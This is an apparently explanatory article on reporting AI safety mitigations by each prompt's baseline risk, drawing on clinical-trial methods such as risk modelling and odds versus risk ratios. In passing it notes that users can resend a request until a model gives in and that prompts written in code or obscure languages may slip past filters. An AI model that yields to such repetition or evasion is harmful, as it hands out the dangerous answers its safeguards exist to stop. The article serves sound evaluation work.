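# Measuring and reporting the effect of AI safety training by the baseline risk of the prompt

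## What does it mean for a safety measure to help most where risk is highest?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give harmful answers. Developers try to prevent this with several kinds of measures, called mitigations. Safety training teaches a model to decline a dangerous request or redirect it to something safer. Filters block dangerous questions or answers. Standing instructions set rules for the model before the user types anything.

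Developers run a safety evaluation to find out whether a mitigation works. They collect the model's answers to a set of prompts, which are messages a user might send. A grader, either a person or another model, labels each answer harmful or harmless. The share of harmful answers is the harmful-output rate. Developers can then run the same prompts through a reference model, which is the model without the mitigation, and compare the two rates.

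That comparison gives an average effect, which doesn't show which prompts became safer. A mitigation might lower the risk of every prompt a little, or it might fix prompts that seldom went wrong and leave the most failure-prone ones unchanged. Measuring the effect by baseline risk means sorting prompts by how likely the reference model was to fail on them, then checking how the mitigation changed the risk at each level.

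### From one rate to a risk for each prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a typical evaluation. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model and its test results.) Anthropic tested harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counted the answers that did not facilitate the requested harm. Fable 5.1 answered harmlessly 94.67% of the time with no standing instructions and 99.53% of the time with the instructions Anthropic uses on its consumer site, claude.ai. The harmful-output rate therefore fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail.

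There are several ways to state the size of that fall. Here p₀ is the baseline risk, the probability of the bad outcome without the treatment, and p₁ is the probability with it.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction | p₀ − p₁ | 4.86 percentage points |
| Relative risk reduction | (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ | 91% |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 0.084 |

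The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and smaller values mean a stronger protective effect. Few people think in odds, but the measure is hard to avoid. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* points out that regression methods for comparing treatment effects typically use odds ratios or hazard ratios.

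All of these figures are averages over prompts. Each prompt also has its own risk, because a language model normally writes its answer by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal in one conversation and a harmful answer in the next.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use "query-risk" to mean the probability that a model's randomly sampled answer to a given prompt counts as harmful. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next piece of text. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to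 each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Rare grading mistakes could inflate these large numbers, because they add up over 10,000 draws. A grader that mislabelled one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of safe prompts at least once. But the same grader flagged far fewer requests for Olmo-3-7B, so grading mistakes probably do not explain most of the Llama result. A simpler explanation is that many requests have a low but real chance of a harmful answer. Even a one-in-a-million risk produces about one harmful answer a day when a model handles a million queries a day.

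The number of answers a developer samples can even change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues found that the Llama model with 8 billion parameters failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when they sampled few answers, but on more when they sampled 1,000. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging each prompt by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), estimated failure rates started near zero with few samples and stabilized only after a moderate number.

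The baseline risk of a prompt is the probability that the reference model answers it harmfully. The harmful-output rate in an evaluation estimates the average of these probabilities across the prompts in the set. The reference model may already have had safety training. In the Anthropic comparison it had, and the mitigation was the set of instructions added on top.

Baseline risk, the chance that the reference model fails on a prompt, is also different from how dangerous the prompt's subject is. A request for help with a bomb is about a dangerous subject, but its baseline risk may be close to zero because the reference model almost always refuses. Developers often use "risk" to mean the danger of the subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", which include conversations about self-harm and violence where the danger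 emerges only from the wider context. This claim is about severity and difficulty. It may well be true, but readers cannot learn from it how the improvement varied with the older model's chance of failing.

A prompt's severity is an imperfect guide to that chance. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators rate 1,250 prompts and their answers on the same four-level scale of harm. The annotators rated 141 answers as harmful to some degree, and 32 of those followed prompts they had rated entirely safe. Most of the 32 were mild, and none reached the highest level. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover the scale evenly, so the proportions can't be used to estimate rates in ordinary use. Still, sorting prompts by apparent severity would group some harmful answers with the safest prompts.

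### Two mitigations with the same headline number

Suppose an evaluation has 100 prompts. The reference model gives a harmful answer half the time on each of ten prompts, one time in ten on each of another 50, and never on the remaining 40. If the developer runs every prompt once, the first ten prompts produce five harmful answers on average and the next 50 produce another five, for a harmful-output rate of 10%.

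Mitigation A halves the risk of every prompt. Mitigation B eliminates the risk of the 50 prompts that failed occasionally but leaves the risk of the ten worst unchanged.

| Prompts | Number | Baseline risk | Risk with A | Risk with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 10 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Occasional failures | 50 | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Never fail | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **100** | **10%** | **5%** | **5%** |

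Both mitigations reduce the average rate from 10% to 5%, so both have an absolute risk reduction of five percentage points, a relative risk reduction of 50% and an odds ratio of 0.47. Choosing a different summary measure would not distinguish them, because each is calculated from the same two averages. A larger evaluation would not distinguish them either, because it would only estimate those averages more precisely.

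Although B does nothing about the worst prompts, it may still be the better mitigation if one is mainly worried about how many prompts can eventually work. Under A, a user who keeps sending the same request until the model gives in will eventually succeed with all 60 prompts, after an average of four attempts for each of the ten worst and 20 for each of the others. Under B, the same user needs only two attempts on average for each of the ten worst prompts, but never succeeds with the other 50.

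Separate rates for the two groups of prompts would show the difference, since they are 25% and 5% under A but 50% and 0% under B. Hu and colleagues make a related criticism of standard safety metrics, which count harmful outputs but don't show how risk changed between prompt and response. They propose pairing each response with its prompt. Distinguishing A from B also requires pairing the reference model's results with the mitigated model's results on the same prompts.

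Results by topic show developers where to look, but they don't replace results by baseline risk. Anthropic reports, for instance, that Fable 5.1 without standing instructions scored almost two percentage points below the earlier Claude Opus 5, and that most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances. One topic can contain both requests that the model nearly always refuses and requests that it often answers, so an average over the topic can hide the same A-or-B ambiguity as an average over the whole set.

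### Three meanings of "concentrates"

The claim that a mitigation's benefit is concentrated in high-risk prompts can mean any of three things, and the result for mitigation A is different under each.

- **Absolute drop per prompt.** Does the probability of harm fall by more percentage points on a high-risk prompt? Under A it does: by 25 points on each of the worst prompts and by five on each of the occasional failures.
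- **Relative drop per prompt.** Does the mitigation remove a larger fraction of the risk? Under A it does not. The fraction is one half everywhere.
- **Share of all harm avoided.** Do the high-risk prompts account for most of the harmful answers prevented? Under A the split is even, with 2.5 of the five avoided answers coming from each group.

Unlike the drop in risk per prompt, the share of avoided harm that comes from the worst prompts depends on how many prompts of each kind there are. If we removed five of the ten worst prompts and left the rest of the set alone, Mitigation A would still cut the risk of each of the other five by 25 points, or by half, but together they would account for only a third of the harm avoided. A developer who wants to know the share in real use therefore needs to know how often each kind of prompt occurs there, which can't be learned from the make-up of a test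 set.

Mitigation B does not concentrate its benefit at high risk in any of these senses. A third mitigation could do so in all of them. If it cut the risk of the worst prompts from 50% to 10%, and the risk of prompts that fail occasionally from 10% to 8%, the average would again be 5%. The worst prompts would have the larger absolute drop (40 percentage points against 2) and the larger relative drop (80% against 20%), and would account for four fifths of the harm avoided.

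Statisticians use the term effect modification when the effect of a treatment varies with some characteristic, such as a patient's age or a prompt's baseline risk. Whether the effect varies can depend on the scale used to measure it. Mitigation A shows effect modification by baseline risk on the absolute scale but not on the relative scale. It also shows effect modification on the odds scale, with an odds ratio of 0.33 for the worst prompts and 0.47 for the occasional failures. An effect can also vary on the relative scale but not on the absolute scale. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The difference is the same in both groups, but the outcome doubles in the first and rises by only a third in the second. The claim "The mitigation works better on risky prompts" is therefore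 not definite until the scale is specified.

### Who needs to know

This breakdown is most directly useful for deciding what to build next. After mitigation B, all the remaining failures in the example come from ten prompts, so more of B would help only if it reduced failures on those prompts. After A, half of the remaining failures are on other prompts, and another round of A might halve them again. A developer who sees only the 5% has no basis for choosing between these plans.

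Readers of system cards have a harder time because they also have to work out what kind of prompts went into the average. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a company considering the model for its own customers cannot use the published rates as its expected failure rate. It would learn more from the effect at several levels of baseline risk, because it could compare those levels with the requests it expects to receive.

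Regulators approach this question by looking at the worst cases. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework that sets out how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks under rules that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. An official who wants to know whether a safeguard works where the model is most likely to fail could not learn this from the average, which is reassuring and identical for A and B.

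Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer. Patients in a clinical trial differ widely in how likely they are to suffer the outcome that the treatment should prevent. Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*, describe a hypothetical treatment that cuts everyone's risk by a quarter. The overall rate falls from 8% to 6%, but hardly any patient gets that average benefit of two percentage points. Three quarters of the patients start at a risk of 4% and gain only one point, while the others start at 20% and gain five. Kent and colleagues proposed that trial reports show both the absolute and the relative risk reduction at different levels of predicted baseline risk.

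The benefit can be just as uneven in real trials. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power* (Hayward, Kent and colleagues, 2006) describes a reanalysis of GUSTO, a large trial that compared two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. A quarter of the patients accounted for more than 60% of the net benefit of the better drug. The reanalysis sorted patients by predicted benefit, which depended on the risk of bleeding in the brain and the delay before treatment as well as the baseline risk of death. The original trial report compared subgroups in the traditional way and did not accurately identify the patients who gained nothing.

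## How do clinical trials show benefit by baseline risk?

Trial reports usually check whether a treatment helps some patients more than others by comparing subgroups one characteristic at a time, for example men with women, older patients with younger ones, and patients with diabetes with those without it. A safety evaluation that reports results separately by topic, and then by language, does the same. This method has a poor record in medicine, so some statisticians began sorting patients by baseline risk instead.

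### The trouble with one characteristic at a time

*The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems with subgroup comparisons. First, they have low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real difference. Second, researchers make many of them, usually with little prior reason to expect any particular one to matter, so some differences appear by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Third, each patient belongs to many subgroups. If a drug seems to work better in women but worse in people over 75, an 80-year-old woman still doesn't know whether to take it.

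Enrolling more patients would give trials more power to detect differences between subgroups. A companion paper by Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020), *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement: explanation and elaboration*, puts the requirement at four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect if the subgroups are well balanced and the difference between them is about as large as the overall effect. Most cases are less favourable and need an even larger sample.

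Hayward and colleagues used simulated trials to measure how much power the method loses. Each trial had 8,800 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 25% relative reduction in risk. The treatment halved every patient's five-year risk of the bad outcome, but each year it also caused serious complications in three patients per thousand, whatever their baseline risk. For a patient with baseline risk p, the net absolute benefit over five years is therefore

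0.5p − 0.015

which is zero when p is 3%. Patients below that level are worse off with the treatment.

A subgroup comparison would often miss variation in benefit. Even when half the patients had a risk factor that tripled the odds of the outcome, comparing patients with and without the factor had only a 44% chance of detecting the variation. For a factor that doubled the odds, the chance was 22%. The second case is more realistic, because few single risk factors more than double the risk.

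To see why, suppose that four independent risk factors each double the odds of the outcome, and that each is present in half the patients. A patient with none of them has a baseline risk of 0.75%, the figure Hayward and colleagues used in most of their simulations.

| Patients | Baseline risk | Risk with treatment, including complications | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without one given factor | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.3 points worse |
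| With that factor | 4.8% | 3.9% | 0.9 points better |
| With none of the four | 0.75% | 1.9% | 1.1 points worse |
| With all four | 10.8% | 6.9% | 3.9 points better |

A conventional subgroup analysis compares the first two rows. Both groups mix high-risk and low-risk patients, so they are close to the average and to each other. Counting each patient's risk factors separates the extremes, although only one patient in 16 is at either end.

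In the simulations, even this simple count from zero to four gave much more power than testing the factors one by one. It also replaced several tests with one, which reduces the chance of a false positive. However, a score that predicted the outcome poorly could still have low power.

Real patients differ in risk at least as much as these simulated ones. In their 2010 proposal for reporting trials by risk, Kent and colleagues noted that the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk often has 5 to 20 times the outcome rate of the lowest quarter.

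### One number for each patient

The count of risk factors is a crude prognostic score, a concept that Hansen (2008) set out in *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score*. A prognostic score is a single number, built from characteristics known beforehand, that predicts the outcome without treatment. It is usually written as

m(b) = E[Y(0) | B = b]

where B stands for the patient's recorded characteristics, Y(0) is the outcome the patient would have without the treatment, and E means the average. When the outcome either happens or doesn't, m(b) is simply the baseline risk of patients with characteristics b.

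Hansen's definition is a little wider. *Assignment-Control Plots* (2021) explains that any function of the characteristics qualifies if, among patients with the same score, the characteristics give no further information about the untreated outcome. One patient may have a 10% risk because of age and another because of diabetes, and both get the same score. This makes the score useful, but it is also a limitation, since age and diabetes might change how well the treatment works.

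The propensity score in Hansen's title is older and better known than the prognostic score. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) defined it as the probability that a patient receives a particular treatment, given the patient's recorded characteristics. Researchers use it when doctors rather than chance decided who got the treatment. A prognostic score instead predicts the patient's outcome without the treatment.

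In a randomized trial, the propensity score can't separate patients. GUSTO-I, the heart attack trial mentioned earlier, assigned 10,348 patients to the drug tPA and 20,162 to streptokinase, according to *Implementation of the PATH Statement*. Every patient therefore had about a 34% chance of getting tPA, even though their risk of dying varied widely.

*A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* extends the sorting of patients by risk to databases of ordinary medical care. Because these patients weren't randomly assigned to drugs, it also adjusts for recorded differences between those who took one drug and those who took another. In its test case, which compared two types of blood pressure drug, patients at low risk of a heart attack got a negligible absolute benefit on all three main outcomes.

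Researchers can fix a prognostic score before a trial produces any results. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Binary Outcomes Using Stratification* (2022) uses an algorithm that learns the score from historical patients, and uses the same patients' data to choose the boundaries that divide trial patients into fifths. It does this to estimate the overall effect more precisely, but the same procedure would also work for comparing effects between risk groups.

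### Risk modelling step by step

Risk modelling means predicting patients' baseline risk, then comparing treatment effects across risk levels. *Integrated care in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Trinks-Roerdink, Geersing and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to ALL-IN, a Dutch trial of 1,240 patients aged 65 or over with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Some general practices gave patients integrated care, with quarterly check-ups, monitoring of their blood thinners and easy access to specialists, while others gave the usual care. Integrated care cut deaths by about 45%, but it takes a lot of time and money, so the researchers wanted to know whether every patient needed it.

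First they needed a risk model. An external model, built on other patients, is preferable because it can't have been fitted to the trial's chance results. No suitable model for death existed, so they built one from another Dutch trial with 2,355 patients, 261 of whom had died. The model used age, sex and a few common diagnoses, such as heart failure and diabetes.

They then checked the model on the ALL-IN patients, where its c-statistic was 0.72, the same as in the data used to build it. A c-statistic is roughly the chance that a model gives a higher predicted risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.72 is decent, but it means the model ranks roughly 28% of such pairs in the wrong order.

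Next they predicted every patient's risk of death from the same characteristics, ignoring which care the patient received. The median predicted risk over about two years was 7% in the integrated-care group and 9% in the usual-care group. Reporting predicted risk for each group lets readers see imbalances like this one, which can easily arise by chance when a trial randomizes only 26 practices.

The researchers divided the patients into four equal groups by predicted risk and compared the two kinds of care within each. These are the results at the two ends:

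| Risk quarter | Deaths under usual care | Absolute risk reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4.6% | 3.3 points | −0.4 to 7.0 |
| Highest | 31.0% | 12.0 points | 2.7 to 22.0 |

Finally, they tested whether the relative effect changed with risk. Kent and colleagues write the general form of such a test as a regression, which in slightly simplified notation is

risk = f(α + βT + γL + δLT)

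Here T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, L is the risk score on the regression's scale, and f converts the total into a probability. The coefficient δ measures how the relative effect changes as the score rises. If δ is zero, the treatment has the same odds ratio at every level of risk.

ALL-IN followed patients over time, so its analysis used the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two groups die. A test of whether the hazard ratio varied with risk gave a p-value of 0.90, so there was no sign that it did. Trinks-Roerdink and colleagues concluded that all patients seem to benefit about equally in relative terms, but that high-risk patients gain more in absolute terms and should get priority.

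This is sensible advice, but the evidence for a constant relative effect is weak. Only 135 patients died. Dividing the absolute reductions by the death rates under usual care gives a relative reduction of about 72% in the lowest quarter and 39% in the highest, but the trial was too small to show whether that difference is real. The confidence intervals for the absolute reductions also overlap. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, because they had designed the trial to show that integrated care was no worse than usual care and didn't expect it to be better.

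Quarters are easy to read, but two almost identical patients on either side of a boundary get different estimates. To avoid this, Trinks-Roerdink and colleagues also plotted benefit against risk as a continuous curve. For a 71-year-old man with diabetes and vascular disease, integrated care would lower the two-year risk of death from 7.6% to 4.8%, so treating 36 such men would prevent one death. For an 89-year-old man who also had heart failure, the risk would fall from 29.6% to 20.3%, so treating 11 such men would prevent one death.

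Splitting patients into quarters by predicted risk can also hide a bad risk model, because the split depends only on how patients rank. Kent and colleagues give the example of a diabetes prevention trial in which an outside model and one built within the trial produced nearly identical results by quarter, even though the outside model's predicted percentages were badly off for these patients. Grouping patients by fixed thresholds, such as "above 10%", would have exposed the problem.

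### What the PATH Statement recommends

The procedure that Trinks-Roerdink and colleagues followed comes from the PATH Statement. A panel of 16 people, most of them specialists in trials and prediction, reviewed the literature, ran simulations and voted on each recommendation. They distinguished risk modelling from effect modelling, which predicts the treatment effect directly from patients' characteristics and their interactions with treatment:

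risk = f(α + βT + γ₁x₁ + … + γₚxₚ + δ₁x₁T + … + δₚxₚT)

Each characteristic x now has its own δ, so age and diabetes can change the effect differently. In principle this is better, since two patients with the same baseline risk may respond differently. But with ten characteristics there are ten interactions to estimate instead of one, and trials are rarely large enough to estimate even one well.

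Effect modelling therefore brings back many of the problems of subgroup analysis. Kent and colleagues warn that a flexible model can make some patients seem to benefit and others seem to be harmed even when the treatment does nothing. They recommend including an interaction when there is strong prior evidence for it, as there is for the delay before a patient gets a clot-dissolving drug. The panel thought it was too early to recommend a method for models that search the data for interactions.

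The panel also advised that risk modelling is most likely to be worth doing when the treatment has a well-established overall effect. In a reanalysis of earlier trials, it gave doctors no useful information in any of the 18 that had found no overall effect. The main exception is a treatment that can both cause and prevent the same outcome. Carotid surgery, for example, prevents some strokes and causes others, so an average effect of zero could hide benefit in one group and harm in another.

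Risk modelling is also more useful when benefit and harm are close to balanced. Suppose the average risk is 25% and a treatment is worth its burdens only if it lowers risk by at least three percentage points. If it cuts everyone's risk by 15% in relative terms, the average patient's risk falls by 3.8 points and they should take it, but anyone with a baseline risk below 20% should not. In Kent and colleagues' example, almost half the patients fell below that cut-off. If the treatment halved everyone's risk, the cut-off would be 6%, and sorting patients by risk would change far fewer decisions.

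Risk modelling also requires that patients differ in risk and that the risk model can tell them apart. The panel couldn't agree on whether a low overall outcome rate is another good reason to use it. The argument in favour is that when the overall rate is low, risk tends to be concentrated in a few patients. With an overall rate of 6% and a c-statistic of 0.80, the lowest-risk quarter would have a rate of about 1%, and most of the benefit might come from the highest-risk quarter. The argument against is that a trial's outcome rate is uncertain and may be different elsewhere. Developers of language models face the same question, because the overall rate of harmful answers is often low.

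The panel cautions that doctors should base decisions on the absolute effect, and shouldn't assume that a statistically significant interaction means a difference large enough to change treatment. It also says researchers should report side effects for each risk group, because the patients who could benefit most may also face the greatest harm. For instance, stroke patients at high risk of another stroke may benefit more from the drug pioglitazone, but they are also more likely to break a bone because of it.

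Models that use different characteristics can assign different risks to the same patient, and none of these is the patient's one true risk. The relation between risk and benefit therefore depends partly on the model.

### Trials where the average misled

The GUSTO-I trial is large enough to show clearly that benefit rises with baseline risk. Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), reanalysed all 30,510 patients with a risk model based on six characteristics. Within 30 days, 6.3% of the patients given tPA had died, against 7.3% of those given streptokinase, an average benefit of one percentage point. The benefit was 0.2 points in the lowest-risk quarter of patients and 2.4 points in the highest. To prevent one death, doctors would have to give tPA instead of streptokinase to about 500 patients in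 the lowest-risk quarter, but to only about 42 in the highest.

The test for varying relative effects gave a p-value of 0.30. With 2,128 deaths, this is much better evidence for a constant relative effect than ALL-IN could provide, though it isn't proof.

RITA-3 compared early invasive treatment with a more conservative approach in 1,810 patients with unstable heart disease, and counted deaths and heart attacks over five years. The PATH Statement, by Kent and colleagues, shows the results by risk quarter. Early treatment was better on average, and the benefit was very large in the eighth of patients at highest risk. Low-risk patients had gained little in GUSTO-I, but here the two lower quarters seem to have gained nothing. A likely explanation is that the procedure carries some danger for everyone, which cancels the benefit for patients who had little to gain. The relative effect also varied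 with risk, by a statistically significant amount. However, the risk model came from the trial itself and included the treatment strategy among its variables, so I would put less weight on this result than on one from an external score that doesn't use treatment as a variable.

*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a reanalysis of a trial of the blood thinner apixaban that avoids that weakness by using an external model. The patients had cancer, which makes dangerous blood clots more likely, and apixaban roughly halved the rate of clots overall. But the two thirds of patients with a baseline risk below 8% got no benefit from the drug and had more bleeding. The overall result alone would have given doctors good reason to prescribe it to all the patients.

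The average effect can also hide variation when it shows no benefit. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* (Huber, Beilstein and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from 3,010 patients in the Third International Stroke Trial, which compared the clot-dissolving drug alteplase with placebo. Alteplase changed the chance of being alive and independent after six months by −1.5 percentage points (confidence interval −4.9 to 1.9), so there was no clear overall effect. Yet the effect varied strongly with how likely the patient was to recover (p = 0.0003). The drug may have helped patients who were unlikely to recover and harmed those who were most likely to.

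Huber and colleagues also compared their risk groups with ordinary subgroups by age and sex. Predicted chances of recovery overlapped heavily between men and women and between age groups, but the risk quarters covered a much wider range.

The stroke result is plausible, because alteplase can cause bleeding in the brain and a patient who would have recovered without it gains little to offset that risk. The result also fits the PATH panel's exception for treatments that both cause and prevent the outcome. But it comes from a trial with no overall effect and a risk model built on the same patients, so it needs confirmation before anyone withholds the drug because of it.

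### How often the analyses find something

Individual trials can be picked because they make the point well, so Selby and colleagues' more systematic search is useful. They looked for reports published between January 2020 and July 2024 that cited the PATH Statement and applied predictive models to randomized trials, and found 65 reports covering 162 trials.

They judged a claim of varying effects credible if, for example, the researchers had tested few interactions, had prior evidence for them and had not chosen cut-off points to suit the data. Holding up in a separate group of patients counted heavily in a claim's favour.

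| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed that the effect varied | 23 | 31 |
| Credible claims | 20 | 10 |
| Credible share of claims | 87% | 32% |

In 24 of the 65 reports, the variation was credible and large enough to justify treating some patients differently. In 19 of those 24, one treatment had done better overall, but the models identified groups, ranging from 5% to 67% of the patients, who could expect no benefit from it or might be harmed.

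The criteria partly explain the gap between 87% and 32%. They favor analyses that test few interactions and have a good theoretical reason to expect them, and a risk model tests only one, with good reason to expect the absolute effect to vary. David Kent, who led the PATH Statement, was also one of the review's four authors. The search covered only work that cited the statement, so the results don't show how often treatment effects vary in trials generally.

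However, more direct evidence suggests that effect models are unreliable. Two teams applied the same type of machine-learning model to the same pair of blood pressure trials, and only one found that the effect varied. Two analyses of a trial of the blood thinner dabigatran also disagreed about whether the effect varied. In another case, the result changed with the random number used to start the algorithm.

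Effect modelling predicted benefit in new patients better than risk modelling did in one of the seven reports that tried both methods. That report covered trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, where effect modelling identified a blood marker of inflammation that the risk model didn't include. Risk modelling can't find a characteristic that predicts benefit but has little to do with baseline risk.

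Researchers have been slow to adopt even risk modelling, the simpler method. The panel recommends it for trials with a positive overall result, but only 25 of the 48 reports on such trials included it. Fewer than half of the risk analyses used an external model.

The direction of the variation differed more between analyses than the trials above might suggest. In 13 of the 23 risk analyses with claimed variation, the effect varied only in absolute terms. In the other ten, the relative effect seemed to vary too. It appeared larger for high-risk patients in five, largest for patients in the middle of the risk range in three, and confined to the lowest-risk patients in two.

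Those last five analyses are the closest medical parallel to mitigation B, which had no effect on the worst prompts. In one trial, vitamin A injections protected the lungs of extremely premature babies in the lower-risk half, but showed no sign of helping the highest-risk quarter. Implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, prevented deaths mainly among heart failure patients in the third and fourth of five equal-sized risk groups. In a pooled analysis of patients in hospital with COVID-19, high doses of the blood thinner heparin helped the 60% at lowest risk and seemed to harm the 30% at highest risk.

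Selby and colleagues suggest that some very ill patients have irreversible damage or are in danger from causes the treatment doesn't address. The heparin result may have a more specific explanation. How well patients were breathing at the start was the strongest predictor of a bad outcome, and it also seemed to determine whether heparin worked.

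## Is a larger drop at high risk a stronger effect or only arithmetic?

In GUSTO-I, the heart attack patients at highest risk gained far more from tPA in absolute terms than those at lowest risk, but the relative effect did not clearly vary with risk. This could mean that tPA works better in high-risk patients, or that it works equally well in everyone and high-risk patients have more risk to remove. Developers face the same choice of interpretation when safety training lowers the risk by 30 percentage points on one group of prompts and by one point on another. To choose, they need to know how large a drop an equally strong effect would produce at each level of baseline risk.

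### Two kinds of constant effect

First suppose that a mitigation multiplies the risk of every prompt by the same number r, the risk ratio. A prompt with baseline risk p ends up with risk rp, so the absolute risk reduction is

p − rp = p(1 − r)

which grows in step with p. Mitigation A, for example, had a risk ratio of 0.5.

Now suppose that a mitigation multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by the same number t for every prompt. The odds p/(1 − p) become tp/(1 − p). Dividing odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, so

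new risk = tp / (1 − p + tp)

and subtracting this from p gives

absolute risk reduction = (1 − t)p(1 − p) / (1 − p + tp)

The reduction is small when p is near zero, because there is little risk to remove. It is also small when p is near one, because of the factor 1 − p. To find the peak, note that the new risk rises at a rate of t/(1 − p + tp)² as p rises. As long as this rate is below one, the gap between the old risk and the new one keeps widening. The gap is widest when the rate equals one, which happens at

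p = 1 / (1 + √t)

At that point the new risk is exactly 1 − p.

Here are both kinds of effect with the constant set to 0.2:

| Baseline risk | New risk, risk ratio 0.2 | Absolute reduction | New risk, odds ratio 0.2 | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8 points | 0.2% | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 2.0% | 8.0 points | 2.2% | 7.8 points |
| 50% | 10.0% | 40.0 points | 16.7% | 33.3 points |
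| 69% | 13.8% | 55.2 points | 30.8% | 38.2 points |
| 90% | 18.0% | 72.0 points | 64.3% | 25.7 points |
| 99% | 19.8% | 79.2 points | 95.2% | 3.8 points |

For baseline risks up to about 10% the two are almost the same, so you can't distinguish them with an evaluation in which the reference model seldom fails. At 99% they differ greatly. A developer who measures an 80% relative reduction on prompts that rarely fail therefore can't assume the same reduction on prompts that nearly always fail.

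Doctors seldom need to worry about the falling part of the odds-ratio curve, because most trial patients are well below the peak. In GUSTO-I, for example, about 7% of patients died. Prompts can have much higher baseline risks, especially if someone wrote them to defeat the reference model's safety training, so the medical rule of thumb that absolute benefit rises with risk may not hold for them.

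If every prompt has a risk ratio of 0.2, the average harmful-output rate also falls to 0.2 of its old value, but a shared odds ratio doesn't carry over to the average. Suppose half the prompts have a baseline risk of 1% and half 99%, and the mitigation has an odds ratio of 0.2 on all of them. The average rate falls only from 50% to 47.7%, which is an odds ratio of 0.91. Someone who saw only the averages would think the mitigation did almost nothing, although it cut the odds on every prompt by 80%.

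### One set of results, three answers

Take just the 1% and 50% rows for the constant odds ratio, and ask whether the benefit is concentrated in the high-risk prompts.

| Scale | Prompts at 1% | Prompts at 50% | Where is the effect larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | 0.8 points | 33.3 points | High risk |
| Relative reduction | 80% | 67% | Low risk |
| Odds ratio | 0.2 | 0.2 | Neither |

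All three answers are correct. A constant risk ratio is just as easy to misread. If the risk ratio is 0.2 for every prompt, the odds ratio is 0.198 for a prompt with a baseline risk of 1% and 0.0025 for one at 99%. An analyst who tested for an interaction on the odds scale would find a large one, and might report that the mitigation was far more effective on the prompts with the highest baseline risk.

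Absolute and relative effects can also trend in opposite directions in real data. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* compared thiazide-type diuretics with ACE inhibitors in a database of Medicaid patients. Over two years, the diuretics reduced the risk of a heart attack by 0.25 percentage points more than ACE inhibitors did in patients with a predicted risk below 1% (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.48), and by 1.57 points more in those above 1.5% (0.49 to 2.65). But the relative advantage tended to be larger in the lower-risk groups. Doctors had chosen which drug each patient received, and the researchers couldn't fully balance the two sets of patients, so the figures are better as an illustration than as medical advice.

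Relative reductions also depend on whether one counts the bad outcomes or the good ones. When Anthropic added its claude.ai instructions to Fable 5.1, the share of harmful answers fell by 91%, but the share of harmless answers rose by only 5%, even though both figures describe the same results. Odds ratios avoid this problem, since counting harmless answers instead of harmful ones only changes the ratio from t to 1/t.

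### What could produce each curve

How a mitigation works gives some reason to expect a particular curve. The mechanisms below are idealised, and real mitigations probably combine several of them.

Suppose a filter reads each answer before the user sees it and catches 80% of the harmful ones, whatever the prompt. Then 20% of the harmful answers get through at every level of baseline risk, so the risk ratio is always 0.2. This holds only if harmful answers to high-risk prompts are as easy to recognise as other harmful answers. If people wrote those prompts in code or in an obscure language to get past the filter, it might catch fewer of the answers.

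A filter on prompts works differently, because it may block a given prompt every time or never. If it blocks 80% of prompts at each level of risk, the average risk ratio is still 0.2 at each level, but no single prompt has that ratio, because the risk falls to zero for the blocked prompts and stays the same for the rest.

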